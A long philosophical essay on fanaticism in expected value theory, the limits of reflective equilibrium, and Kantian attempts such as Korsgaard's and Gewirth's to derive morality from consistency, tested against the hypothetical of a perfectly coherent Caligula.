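Suppose one programme is certain to save 900 lives, while another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10<sup>15</sup> lives and will otherwise save nobody. Expected value theory ranks options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The second programme has an expected value of 10<sup>15</sup> / 10<sup>12</sup>, or 1,000 lives, so it ranks higher, even though choosing it will almost certainly save nobody and let 900 people die.

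*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) states the general principle that, for any sure good and any chance of a prize, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Wilkinson illustrates it with a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice, and would still be if the bednets saved a billion people.

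It is tempting to conclude that expected value theory is false. But there are arguments for fanaticism that do not assume it.

### The price of refusing

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so you accept. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with a probability of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, and you die that night.

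There are three ways to avoid contradicting yourself about these deals. You can be reckless, which is nearly the same as being a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense, and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. You can be timid, and hold that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Or you can deny that "better than" is transitive, and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

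Wilkinson admits that the devil's deals alone might not persuade someone to reject timidity, which may seem the obvious choice. A second argument is harder to dismiss. If you would not give up 900 certain lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving others, however many, would you give up one certain life for such a chance if it could save enough people?

If you would give up one life for the gamble, your ranking reverses when both options are multiplied by 900, because you refuse to give up 900 lives even for 900 times the prize. The stakes have grown in exact proportion and each life counts the same, yet your ranking has changed. If you would not give up even one life, or any smaller benefit, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, where no prize at the lower probability is better than a trivial prize at the higher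 one.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid people must let distant galaxies affect their choices. Suppose two options lead to different numbers of happy lives, where *N* is a trillion times *n* and the probability *p* is more than a trillion times *q*.

| | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option B** | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| **Option C** | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

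C offers a far larger prize than B at a slightly lower probability, so a timid theory implies that in some such case C is no better. Now suppose that the *n* lives in the first column are in another galaxy, where we cannot affect them. B then adds only a chance *q* of *n* lives, while C adds a chance *p* of *N* lives. C offers a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability, but the timid theory still implies that it is no better.

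Wilkinson makes a similar argument about the past. His example is someone who cares about the total value of all lives ever lived, and who is very unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. With the right spread of uncertainty, adding that unknown value to both options makes the gamble at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. The gamble is then better by stochastic dominance, a principle very few decision theorists dispute. A non-fanatic must therefore take the gamble now, even though he knows that if archaeology revealed exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, he would not think the gamble better, whatever the facts turned out to be.

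Here, someone who tries to make ordinary views about risk coherent comes under pressure to adopt an extreme view, whereas coherence left the views of Hare's Nazi unchanged. He does have to start by believing, roughly, that more lives are always better, with no upper limit on their value. But the argument also works for other goods, since Beckstead and Thomas state their trilemma for any type of payoff that can grow without limit. A Caligula who valued each new victim as much as the last would face the same pressure to stake everything on a minute chance of torturing an astronomical number of people.

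### Replies to the argument for fanaticism

Many people find fanaticism unbelievable. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are poor, and cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. That is a fair reason to distrust intuitions against fanaticism, but it applies to the intuitions that support it too. If we are bad at judging small probabilities and enormous prizes, we may also be wrong that each of the devil's swaps is an improvement.

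Another reply is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that this depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into a very large number of tiny chances, one for each way the years might go, and nobody should ignore all of them. Their better version ignores only the unusually good and bad extremes of a gamble. Even so, near the threshold, it ranks a chance of creating one life at least as high as a slightly smaller chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives.

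Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep standard decision theory and question whether it has fanatical results in practice. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward if you hand over your wallet. Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" response is that keeping the wallet might also lead to a vast reward, by some route nobody has mentioned. It follows an old objection to Pascal's Wager, that there are many possible gods and some may reward unbelief. The response could help with real muggers, but not in a case where, by stipulation, only one option has any chance of the prize.

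Fanatics face problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory allows a gamble that is better than each of its possible outcomes, so whatever you won, you would want to trade it for another try at the gamble. On weak assumptions, such a theory also implies that any chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite good.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) attacks Separability, the principle behind the argument from distant galaxies. According to Separability, if one option is better than another, it stays better when we add the same faraway lives to both. Suppose lottery W has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 happy lives, a 1/4 chance of creating 4, a 1/8 chance of creating 8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. By Separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy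 must then be better than X here and Y there.

Russell arranges for X and Y to depend on W's result, *w*, and on one extra coin.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| **Y** | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| **X and Y together** | 2*w* | 2*w* |

X and Y each have the right probabilities, and together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. So two copies of W are better than X and Y together, even though the result is always the same. If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability cannot be true in general. Russell argues that the general principle behind the Indus Valley argument also conflicts with fanaticism.

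Narrower versions of both principles avoid these contradictions and still support fanaticism when combined with stronger assumptions elsewhere. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of the argument about the past against Russell's objections. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds every remaining consistent view very strange.

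## Reflective equilibrium and the problem of bad starting points (1971 to the 2020s)

Hare's later method can justify a fanatic's killing, and expected value theory can favour a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody. Many people treat such results as evidence against the principles behind them, because they trust their judgment about the case more than the principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls turned this habit into a method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

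The judgments used in reflective equilibrium have moral content, so a person can reject a consistent but horrible principle because of what it implies. The method gives no such protection to someone whose judgments are themselves horrible.

### Adjusting principles and judgments

Suppose Clara is sure that it is wrong to lie to customers and wrong to lie in court, but right to lie to a murderer who asks where her friend is hiding. The principle that lying is always wrong explains her first two judgments but contradicts the third, so she amends it to allow lies that protect someone from serious harm. Under the amended principle, the white lies she tells about her friends' cooking are still wrong, though they had never troubled her. She can add another exception or decide that the white lies were wrong after all. She keeps revising until her principles and judgments agree.

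In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, Clara looks for principles that match the judgments she already has, and changes those judgments only to smooth out irregularities. Rawls preferred the *wide* version, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from philosophy and the sciences. Any of these may lead her to abandon judgments she began with. Nobody could consider every principle and argument, so Rawls treated wide equilibrium as an ideal to approach.

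The requirement that everything fit together is formal, so someone with the opposite verdicts and principles to match could meet it just as well.

### Rawls's filters

For Rawls, reflective equilibrium starts from *considered judgments*, which people make without hesitation when they are well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. These criteria restrict how people make a judgment, but not its content.

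The filter on personal gain does exclude some bad judgments. Caligula enjoys torture, so it excludes his judgment that he may torture people. It also excludes the consistent egoist's judgments about his own affairs, but not those he makes by applying his principle to two strangers, because he has nothing at stake there. If a historian calmly admires Caligula two thousand years later, that judgment passes every filter.

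Filtering out hesitant judgments can even make a bad start worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty, but has little confidence in it. Rawls's rule would discard these hesitant judgments and keep the confident ones. Norman Daniels objected in 1979 that filtering out judgments made while upset may beg moral questions. A person may see how bad a cruelty is only when it upsets her.

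Rawls once used a filter that bears more directly on fanatics. In 1951, as *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007) points out, he required that a considered judgment not result from consciously applying a principle. He later dropped this requirement, which would have excluded verdicts that a fanatic consciously derives from his ideology, but not those that come to him spontaneously.

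### Belief and credibility

Richard Brandt, whose test for rational desires Hare had borrowed, thought the filters did not solve the main problem. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs a person initially holds more strongly are more credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person's equilibrium may be a coherent fiction even if he believes everything in it. If so, making the beliefs more consistent does not bring them closer to the truth.

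Suppose a car in an accident was equally likely to be red or blue, and ten witnesses who have never spoken to one another all say it was red. How strongly their agreement supports this depends on how credible each witness is.

| Chance that each witness is right | Chance that the car was red, given that all ten say so |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 |

Agreement among independent witnesses is strong evidence if each is even slightly reliable, but it is no evidence if they are guessing. If they tend to be wrong, their agreement is evidence against what they say. One person's moral judgments are less independent than such witnesses, since the same upbringing may have produced all of those judgments.

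Some early supporters of the method accepted this point. According to Beisbart and Brun's *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler held in the 1950s that coherence can increase credibility but cannot create it. Brandt challenged the method's supporters to show that considered judgments have any credibility to increase. Without that, he wrote in 1985, the method seems to be no more than a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

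Hare and Peter Singer had made related criticisms soon after Rawls's book appeared. Both suspected that prejudice, religious education and unexamined dogma shape our moral intuitions. Singer later added an argument from evolution. Many people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Singer argued that our ancestors evolved strong emotional reactions to killing at close quarters, but not to killing by diverting a trolley, which became possible only recently. He thought it made no moral difference whether a way of killing was already possible a million years ago.

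This explains how a calm and confident judgment can still be untrustworthy, but it does not supply a better place to start. Beisbart and Brun note that Singer himself relied on basic moral principles that he called rational intuitions. Hare tried to avoid intuitions by starting from people's preferences, but a fanatic's preferences can be as bad a starting point as his judgments.

### Daniels's background theories

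Daniels replied to these critics in 1979 by spelling out what wide equilibrium adds. The reasoner has to bring considered judgments, moral principles, and background theories into agreement. A background theory might be a theory of what a person is or of the role morality plays in society. The background theories must support the principles on partly independent grounds. If they only restate the judgments that the principles already match, they add nothing to a narrow equilibrium.

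Suppose a slaveholder judges that he may whip his slaves, and defends this with the theory that slaves hardly feel pain. If he believes the theory only because it excuses the whipping, it gives his judgment no independent support. But if he is willing to learn about pain from physiology, he will find that the theory is wrong, and his judgment will lose its defence. Background theories can therefore overturn a starting judgment, even one held calmly and confidently.

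They do this most easily when the judgment depends on a factual mistake. Critics of the method use a non-moral example of bad input, the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that a gambler could bring this belief into equilibrium with a matching principle. Catherine Elgin answered that probability theory would correct him. He can also learn from his losses. But Caligula makes no factual mistakes. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and he enjoys hurting them because he knows this.

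If Caligula accepted a *moral* background theory, such as the theory that all persons have equal standing, he would have to condemn his own outlook. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that theories affect an equilibrium only through the reasoner's own judgments, so a theory he finds unconvincing has no effect. Daniels's independence requirement does not help, because Caligula could meet it by supporting his principles with one group of monstrous judgments and his background theories with another. Scientific theories can supply independent evidence about the facts, but on whether suffering matters, moral theories rest on further judgments of the kind Brandt doubted.

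### Kelly and McGrath's random killer

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath illustrate this weakness in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) with a reasoner who starts with the judgment that morality requires killing at random.

1. He is calm, well informed and confident, and he has nothing to gain, so Rawls's filters let the judgment in.
2. He compares principles, weighs arguments and removes contradictions, all without making a procedural error.
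3. He remains surer of this judgment than of anything that conflicts with it, so he revises the other things.
4. He reaches an equilibrium in which morality still requires random killing.

Kelly and McGrath object that the random killer's view is *unreasonable* as well as false, and that following the method perfectly has not made it any more reasonable. They accept that a method of justification can lead to falsehoods. Good evidence can mislead a careful detective, for example, and we may still say that her conclusion was justified. They also don't think it is a decisive objection that people with different starting points may reach different conclusions.

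Defenders of the method can therefore either keep Rawls's definition of a considered judgment and admit that reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify a moral view, or say that a judgment must already be reasonable to count as considered. The second option excludes the random killer at the first step, but it means that a moral view's justification comes mainly from whatever makes its starting judgments reasonable, rather than from adjusting them.

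A modest version of the second option would exclude only judgments that contradict themselves or rest on factual errors, and the random killer's judgment need not do either. A version strong enough to exclude that judgment has to imply that it is unreasonable to think morality requires random killing. Almost everyone would agree, but this version excludes the judgment because of its content, and someone who did not already share our moral views might apply that standard very differently.

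An ordinary person with one isolated belief in random killing would probably lose it, because so many of her other judgments count against it. The case is most convincing if the person is extraordinarily confident in the belief, or if her other judgments are nearly as bad.

### Replies to the random killer

Some defenders say that critics focus too much on the starting judgments and neglect the reflection that follows. T. M. Scanlon stresses that the method involves learning more about our judgments and perhaps modifying them. A person who has done this usually has a more credible view than someone who has not, but Kelly and McGrath's reasoner has also done it.

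Others accept the result but deny that it is a problem. Carl Knight (2017) compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, who may reach unreasonable findings despite apparently following scientific procedure. We do not blame science for that. The comparison is fair, but it implies that following the procedure is not sufficient. The creationist also has to explain away fossils, whereas it is hard to name any similar evidence that the random killer has overlooked.

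According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cath's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2016) offers a bolder reply, that it may not be unreasonable for people whose initial beliefs differ so radically from ours to reach a perverse equilibrium. This reply makes the bad equilibrium fully admissible, and in that respect it resembles Street's view that an agent's reasons depend on his own standpoint.

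Scanlon takes the opposite view. He thinks we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without thinking him justified. We can ask where his reasoning diverged from ours and whether he chose well at that point. This lets us reject the random killer's view, but we rely on our own judgments to do so, and he can use his own judgments to assess our reasoning in the same way.

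Many defenders also refuse to filter judgments by credibility in advance, because choosing the filter is part of the purpose of reflection. Beisbart and Brun agree, but they require that at least some of the judgments that survive the process have credibility that does not come from their coherence with the rest. Baumberger and Brun require the same. This requirement answers Brandt's general objection, since coherence now has some initial credibility to increase. But it is also a version of Kelly and McGrath's second option, applied at the end of the process instead of the start.

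It is hard to say who decides which judgments are credible. Beisbart and Brun leave this to background theories about sources such as memory, testimony and intuition. They argue that a normal person's sense of what is credible tracks actual credibility reasonably well, but a random killer is not normal in this respect. They also say that, for an equilibrium, background theories need only *ascribe* independent credibility to some judgments. The random killer could meet this requirement with a theory on which his own intuitions are especially trustworthy. To exclude him, the judgments must actually be credible, and he cannot establish that by checking whether his views fit together.

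They are right that no method should have to turn arbitrary input into sensible results, and that some bad input may never reach equilibrium. Someone with a jumble of prejudices, for example, may find no principles that fit them all. But this is a better safeguard against confused people than against consistent ones, such as the random killer.

### What a formal model scores

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote the method as a set of rules that a computer can follow. A simulated reasoner has a set of commitments and a theory made up of principles. She picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given the theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The score is a weighted sum of three numbers, each of which is at most 1:

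- **Account** is high when the theory implies all of her commitments and little else.
- **Systematicity** is high when a few principles have many consequences.
- **Faithfulness** is high when she has kept most of her initial commitments.

Their main examples give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. They use seven sentences with no content, only a pattern of implications and contradictions, so any subject with the same pattern will get the same scores. Suppose the seven sentences are two conflicting principles and five judgments about an emperor who enjoys torture and gambling.

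| Judgment | "He may do whatever amuses him" | "He must put his subjects' welfare first" |
|---|---|---|
| He may torture foreign captives for fun | Implies it | Silent |
| He may torture his subjects for fun | Implies it | Contradicts it |
| He may hold games that everyone enjoys | Implies it | Implies it |
| He must not gamble away the grain money | Contradicts it | Implies it |
| He must repair the aqueducts | Silent | Implies it |

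Julia begins with the welfare principle, but she also thinks the emperor may torture captives, torture his subjects and hold games. Her commitments conflict because the welfare principle forbids torturing subjects. The best-scoring solution is to reject the welfare principle and adopt the amusement principle, which explains her other three commitments. She now also believes the emperor may gamble away the grain money.

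Her theory fits her commitments perfectly and has a single principle, so account and systematicity are both 1. She has rejected one initial commitment. The formula for faithfulness divides this by the number of sentences, squares the result and subtracts it from 1, which gives 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.98. Her total is about 0.998. If she had kept the welfare principle instead, her best option would have been to give up both judgments about torture, for a score of about 0.992. Reflection has therefore removed her one decent principle because it did not fit her other commitments.

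Marcus begins with the amusement principle but thinks that the emperor must not gamble away the grain money, must repair the aqueducts and may hold games. His commitments have the same pattern as Julia's, with the principles swapped. He gives up the amusement principle, adopts the welfare principle, and comes to deny that the emperor may torture his subjects. His total is also about 0.998.

The score does not depend on what the sentences mean. If faithfulness had no weight, both final outlooks would score a perfect 1 for either reasoner, so only the reasoners' starting points favour one outlook over the other. Beisbart and colleagues also prove that every best-scoring state is reachable from some set of initial commitments. They intended the model to show that philosophers can state the method precisely and consistently, and it does. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tests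 the model with further simulations, using the same framework of sentences and arguments. One could also try to apply the informal method to AI, and *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares it with the training of language models.

The original model represents narrow equilibrium, but Beisbart and colleagues explain how to add a fixed background theory that the reasoner may not contradict. Julia can no longer adopt the amusement principle if that theory includes the claim that torture for fun is wrong, while Marcus can no longer give that principle up if the theory instead includes the claim that emperors may do as they please.

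## Korsgaard's derivation of morality from consistency, and Gibbard's Caligula (1990 to the 2020s)

In the formal model, a reasoner's final view of torture depends on her starting commitments or on a background theory that someone has fixed for her. Kantians hope to avoid having to fix a theory by finding a commitment that everyone, even Caligula, has simply because they value something.

Korsgaard (1992) gave the best-known argument for such a commitment in her Cambridge lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*. She expanded them into a book in 1996, with comments by four critics, including the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. Gibbard reviewed the book in 1999 and answered it with the example of Caligula.

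### From reflection to humanity

Korsgaard wanted to know what entitles morality to make demands on us when meeting them is hard. Her answer has seven steps.

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Once they have asked, they cannot act until they have an answer.
2. Treating a desire as a reason means acting on a principle, and a free will has to choose that principle for itself.
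3. The bare idea of a principle does not settle whose interests it covers. Your *practical identity* settles that. This is a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living, such as friend, Catholic or psychiatrist.
4. Without any practical identity you would have no reasons, so you could not act.
5. You need a practical identity because you are human, an animal that reflects. So whenever you treat an identity as a source of reasons, you rely on the importance of being human, and you must value your own humanity.
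6. Reasons are public, so other people's humanity gives reasons to you as well as to them.
7. You therefore have moral obligations to other people.

The early steps of Korsgaard's argument are formal, and she acknowledges that they exclude little. She separates the categorical imperative, which requires only that you act on a principle you can will as a law, from the moral law, which requires you to act on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. You can obey the categorical imperative with a law that covers only the desire of the moment, in which case you will do whatever you feel like, or with one that covers the whole of your own life, in which case you will be some sort of egoist.

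She illustrates the test of form with three maxims from Plato. You may keep your own weapon because you want it. You may refuse to return my weapon because I have gone mad and might hurt someone. But you may not refuse to return my weapon because you want it. The bad maxim shares its act with one good maxim and its purpose with the other, so its fault must lie in how the act and the purpose fit together. But whether you can will a maxim as a law depends on who you take yourself to be, and Korsgaard admits that this leaves "an element of relativism" in the argument. Someone who thinks of himself as a conqueror may be happy to will the bad maxim as a law for conquerors.

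Someone could try to block the argument at its first step by acting on a whim and denying that he acted on any principle. Korsgaard answers that he is treating the desire of the moment as a reason, and that this is his principle. That seems right, though it means that very little is needed to count as having a principle at this stage.

The claim that all reasons come from a practical identity is easier to doubt. A father who pulls his daughter out of a river is probably thinking about her, not about himself as a father. Korsgaard can explain why this child's danger moves him more than another's, but he may still say that his reason was the danger, and that it would have been a reason however he saw himself.

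The step to valuing humanity has a gap too. Korsgaard takes it from Kant, who argued that things are important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. But a source need not have the quality it gives to other things. A queen can make a man a knight without being a knight herself. A realist would also reject Kant's premise, since he thinks pain matters whether or not anyone has decided it does.

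Korsgaard supports the step with the case of a communitarian, who holds that people need ties to a particular community and that life is meaningless without them. When he explains why such ties matter, he appeals to what all human beings need, so his reason no longer comes from his own community. This is a good account of how reflection can widen someone's loyalties, but it does not apply to a man who is loyal to his clan and has never thought that the clan's importance depends on human needs.

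### Reasons that belong to everyone

Even if I must value my own humanity, I might not have to value anyone else's. Korsgaard writes that "consistency is not what forces us to share our reasons." On her view, if my humanity makes my desires reasons for me, consistency requires me to accept only that yours makes your desires reasons for *you*. We could each recognise the other's reasons and remain at odds forever. She adds that if consistency did force us to share reasons, I would owe it to myself to treat you well, when the aim was to show that I owe it to you.

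Korsgaard instead uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about private language. Suppose a man gives the name "S" to a sensation that nobody else could identify, even in principle. Whatever feels like S to him then counts as S, so he can never apply the name wrongly. A word that cannot be misapplied has no meaning, so a language private in this way is impossible. Korsgaard argues that reasons work like meanings. A reason requires someone to act, and that person can fail to do so, so there must be one party to give the law and another to obey or disobey it. Both parties can exist within one person, as the self that thinks and the self that acts. But if you can bind yourself in this way, you must also be able to bind someone else in the same way.

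She thinks we can see this in ordinary life. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will feel that you are ignoring me and probably want to offer an excuse. When you and a student agree to meet tomorrow at three, you seem to reach a single decision together. An egoist has to describe this as two private deliberations that happened to reach the same result.

In Korsgaard's most important case, a stranger is tormenting you, and you ask him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He realises that he would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think that his tormentor was obliged to stop. He would think so because he is a person, as you are.

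The argument about language shows at most that other people must be able to *understand* your reasons. Jesse Kalin's chess player understands why his opponent ought to move the bishop, and hopes that he won't. Caligula understands his victims' reasons for wanting him to stop, and enjoys having them explained. When a victim asks how he would like being tortured, he can truthfully answer that he would hate it, much as he would hate being caught in a fire, but would not think his torturer was wronging him. If so, he has made no demand on others that consistency requires him to let them make on him.

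Korsgaard replies that anyone who hears the question as words rather than noise has already acknowledged that the speaker is someone. But Caligula acknowledges this too, since he would get no pleasure from torturing a doll. So the argument needs the further premise that recognising someone as a person gives you a reason to respond to what she asks of you. Korsgaard can fairly say that most of us live as if this were true, because we usually feel we need a reason to ignore people, not a reason to listen to them. But the premise is still a claim about what matters, and someone can deny it without contradicting himself.

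### Cohen's Mafioso

Cohen objected to a different part of the argument. He described an idealized Mafioso who sees no point in relieving suffering or keeping promises for their own sake. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, which means as much to him as moral principles mean to most people. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because otherwise he could not go on being the man he is.

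The Mafioso fits Korsgaard's description of obligation. He reflects, resists his inclinations, and would lose his practical identity if he gave in to them. If obligations arise this way, he seems to have an obligation to kill.

Cohen also doubted that obligation always involves a threat to one's identity. As the philosophy blogger Matthew Wang Downing recounts, Cohen pointed out that an action he regards as wrong may be typical of him, so doing it would hardly make him someone else. Downing thinks that by "identity" Korsgaard means being a free and rational agent, while Cohen means what one is loyal to, whether principles or particular friends. This distinction may remove some of the disagreement, but Korsgaard also derives obligations from being a friend or a member of a nation, and the obligations in the Mafioso's code look very similar.

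In her reply in the 1996 book, Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligation is real, because he endorses it, but she thought he has a deeper obligation to give up his role. If he asked why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does, and the rest of her argument would then commit him to valuing everyone's humanity. She added that reflection has its own rule, which is not to stop until you reach an answer that leaves nothing further to ask.

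This rule requires more than consistency, because a man who stops thinking too soon leaves a question open but does not contradict himself. The rule also implies, uncomfortably, that the Mafioso has at least some real obligation to do hideous things until he has thought the matter through. J. David Velleman thought Korsgaard was conceding a good deal to Cohen here. Her defenders answer that the Mafioso has not reflected enough, so his case does not show what a fully reflective person could endorse.

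### Gibbard's Caligula

Caligula is a harder case because he has finished reflecting. Gibbard offered him as a counterexample in "Morality as consistency in living", a review titled after what he took Korsgaard to be attempting. *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros 2019) describes Korsgaard as the most prominent of those who think no such person is possible.

Caligula can accept much of Korsgaard's argument. He steps back from his desire to torture, asks whether it is a reason, and concludes that it is. He values himself as a torturer and would feel diminished if squeamishness made him spare a victim. He can also agree that his projects matter because he matters. He stops agreeing only when Korsgaard claims that reasons are public, and she has already said that consistency does not establish this claim. She and Gibbard therefore disagree less about consistency than his title suggests.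 They disagree about whether a reason that belongs to one person alone makes any sense.

Some philosophers describe a Caligula who tortures people for fun, while Barros describes one whose only policy in life is to maximize the suffering of others. The Caligula who tortures for fun might stop if he got bored, or if a drug gave him the same enjoyment without the trouble. Barros's Caligula would keep torturing people even if he didn't enjoy it, and he would look after his health and design larger prisons so that he could cause more suffering. He is the more coherent of the two in the fuller sense, since a single aim explains everything he does.

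They also disagree about where Caligula first appeared. Barros cites page 145 of the 1999 review. Bagnoli, a Kantian constructivist, credits an example in this debate to Gibbard's earlier book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), in a note that does not mention Caligula by name. The best-known figure of this type in the 1990 book is an ideally coherent anorexic, who would rather starve to death than have a body plump enough to keep her alive. The two examples serve a similar purpose and are easy to confuse, so the review is the safer source for Caligula.

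In his 1990 book, Gibbard argued that calling an action rational expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that permit it, rather than describing a fact about it. When Gibbard judges that Caligula has no reason to torture, he is applying norms that he accepts for anyone in Caligula's position, including himself if he had Caligula's tastes. He can do this without finding any inconsistency in Caligula. The drawback is that Caligula can use the same words to express his own norms, and by those norms Gibbard is wrong to see no reason to torture.

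Caligula's perfect consistency is useful because it isolates the question, but Barros notes a drawback. In real disputes about values, people often look for contradictions in what the other person has said. Some of our feeling that Caligula must be making a mistake may come from expecting to find a contradiction in his views. Barros guesses that the feeling would weaken, though probably not disappear, in someone who really believed there was none.

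### What every agent needs

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) tried to derive morality without a premise about public reasons. If you act for some purpose, you must think it worth pursuing. You cannot pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so you must regard these as necessary goods. Gewirth argued that you must then claim a right to them. Your only ground for the claim is that you are an agent with purposes, and every other agent has the same ground, so you must grant them the same right. He called the result the principle of generic consistency, which requires you to act in accord with the rights of others to freedom and well-being, as well as your own.

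Few critics object to the last step of this argument, which is ordinary universalizability. The step that requires more than consistency is the earlier one, from needing something to having a right to it. Gewirth defended that step by supposing that you refuse to claim the right. You then have to accept that other people are permitted to take your freedom away, which he thought contradicts your belief that you must have it.

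There is no real contradiction if the "must" concerns what *you* need and the "may" concerns what *they* have reason to do. Caligula needs his freedom and will fight to keep it, but he does not have to think that his prisoners would wrong him by locking him up. Bernard Williams made a similar objection in 1985, and Korsgaard refers to it when she explains why morality cannot be derived from consistency alone.

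Gewirth's chief defender, Deryck Beyleveld, answered Korsgaard in a 2015 article. He denied that Gewirth had treated reasons as private, and he thought her appeal to Wittgenstein was unnecessary. On his account, an agent who claims a right has to claim it *as an agent*, so the ground of the claim is not peculiar to him. This is a fair reply to the charge about privacy, but it doesn't apply to Caligula, because he has not claimed a right.

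A more cautious Kantian argument starts from means and ends. It answers an objection by Sharon Street. She thinks that "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" either assumes realism about reasons or is true merely because of what "agent" means, like "a parent must have a child." The reply is that we can also read the sentence as advice about means.

Someone who gives up the plan to officiate at a wedding no longer has a reason to get ordained. But some means, such as being alive, are necessary for every end. Changing your ends would not remove your reason to secure these means, because any new end would require them too. Such reasons would then be categorical, meaning that they do not depend on what you happen to want. Since Street already accepts that people ought to take the means to their ends, she would find it hard to reject these reasons.

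The argument depends on the further premise that some means are necessary for every kind of action. Its supporters point out that even someone who commits suicide has to be alive to do it. That is true, but it gives the organism that values only its own death a reason to stay alive only until it reaches the poisonous plant. The argument gives Caligula a reason to protect his own health and safety, but no reason to spare anyone. Those who use it accept that they need a further argument to get from what an agent must value for himself to what he owes other people.

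### Coherent desires and reasons that need defending

In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles and weighs them against each other. One resembles a deontological principle, which restricts what you may do even to bring about good results, and the other resembles a consequentialist principle, which requires you to bring about good results. The derivation builds on papers from the 2010s in which Michael Smith treated "agent" as a word like "toaster", whose meaning includes a standard for being a good one.

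1. An ideal agent is excellent at finding out what the world is like and at satisfying her desires.
2. These abilities can conflict. If she wants to believe that she is a great poet, whatever the evidence, she can satisfy the desire only by spoiling her ability to find out the truth.
3. To avoid such conflicts, an ideal agent must have a dominant desire not to interfere with her own use of these abilities.
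4. She also has to rely on herself at later times, so the desire must extend to her future self, along with a desire to help that self have the abilities it will need.
5. It would be arbitrary to stop at her own future self, so the desires must cover other agents too.

A Caligula who was an ideal agent in Smith's sense would thus want not to interfere with his victims, and what people have reason to do depends on what their ideal counterparts would want. The fifth step is the one that requires more than consistency. Smith can defend it much as Parfit challenged the egoist, and Caligula can answer as the egoist did, by treating persons differently from times without giving a reason. Caligula can also question the third step. A desire for a comforting falsehood may well undermine an agent's abilities, but Caligula's desires do not, because he needs accurate beliefs about pain to satisfy them.

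In *Moral Reason* (2014), Julia Markovits accepts that a person's reasons must come from ends he already has, which seems to favor Caligula. But she argues that rational reflection on any set of ends leads to valuing humanity. If you pursue something for its own sake, you treat it as worth pursuing, and you ought to be able to explain why it is. Unless you believe, as realists do, that things have value independently of anyone's valuing them, the most likely explanation is that somebody values it. But other people value things too, so you need a reason to think that only your valuing counts.

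Her additional premise is that a rational person may not give himself a special status without justifying it. A similar rule applies to belief. If you and I both looked at the same thermometer in the same light, I would be unreasonable to trust my reading over yours just because it was mine, since we are both trying to find out one temperature. Caligula would dispute that he and his victims are likewise trying to find out one thing, namely what is worth pursuing. He might also say that he never thought torture was *worth* pursuing, and that he can pursue it without thinking so.

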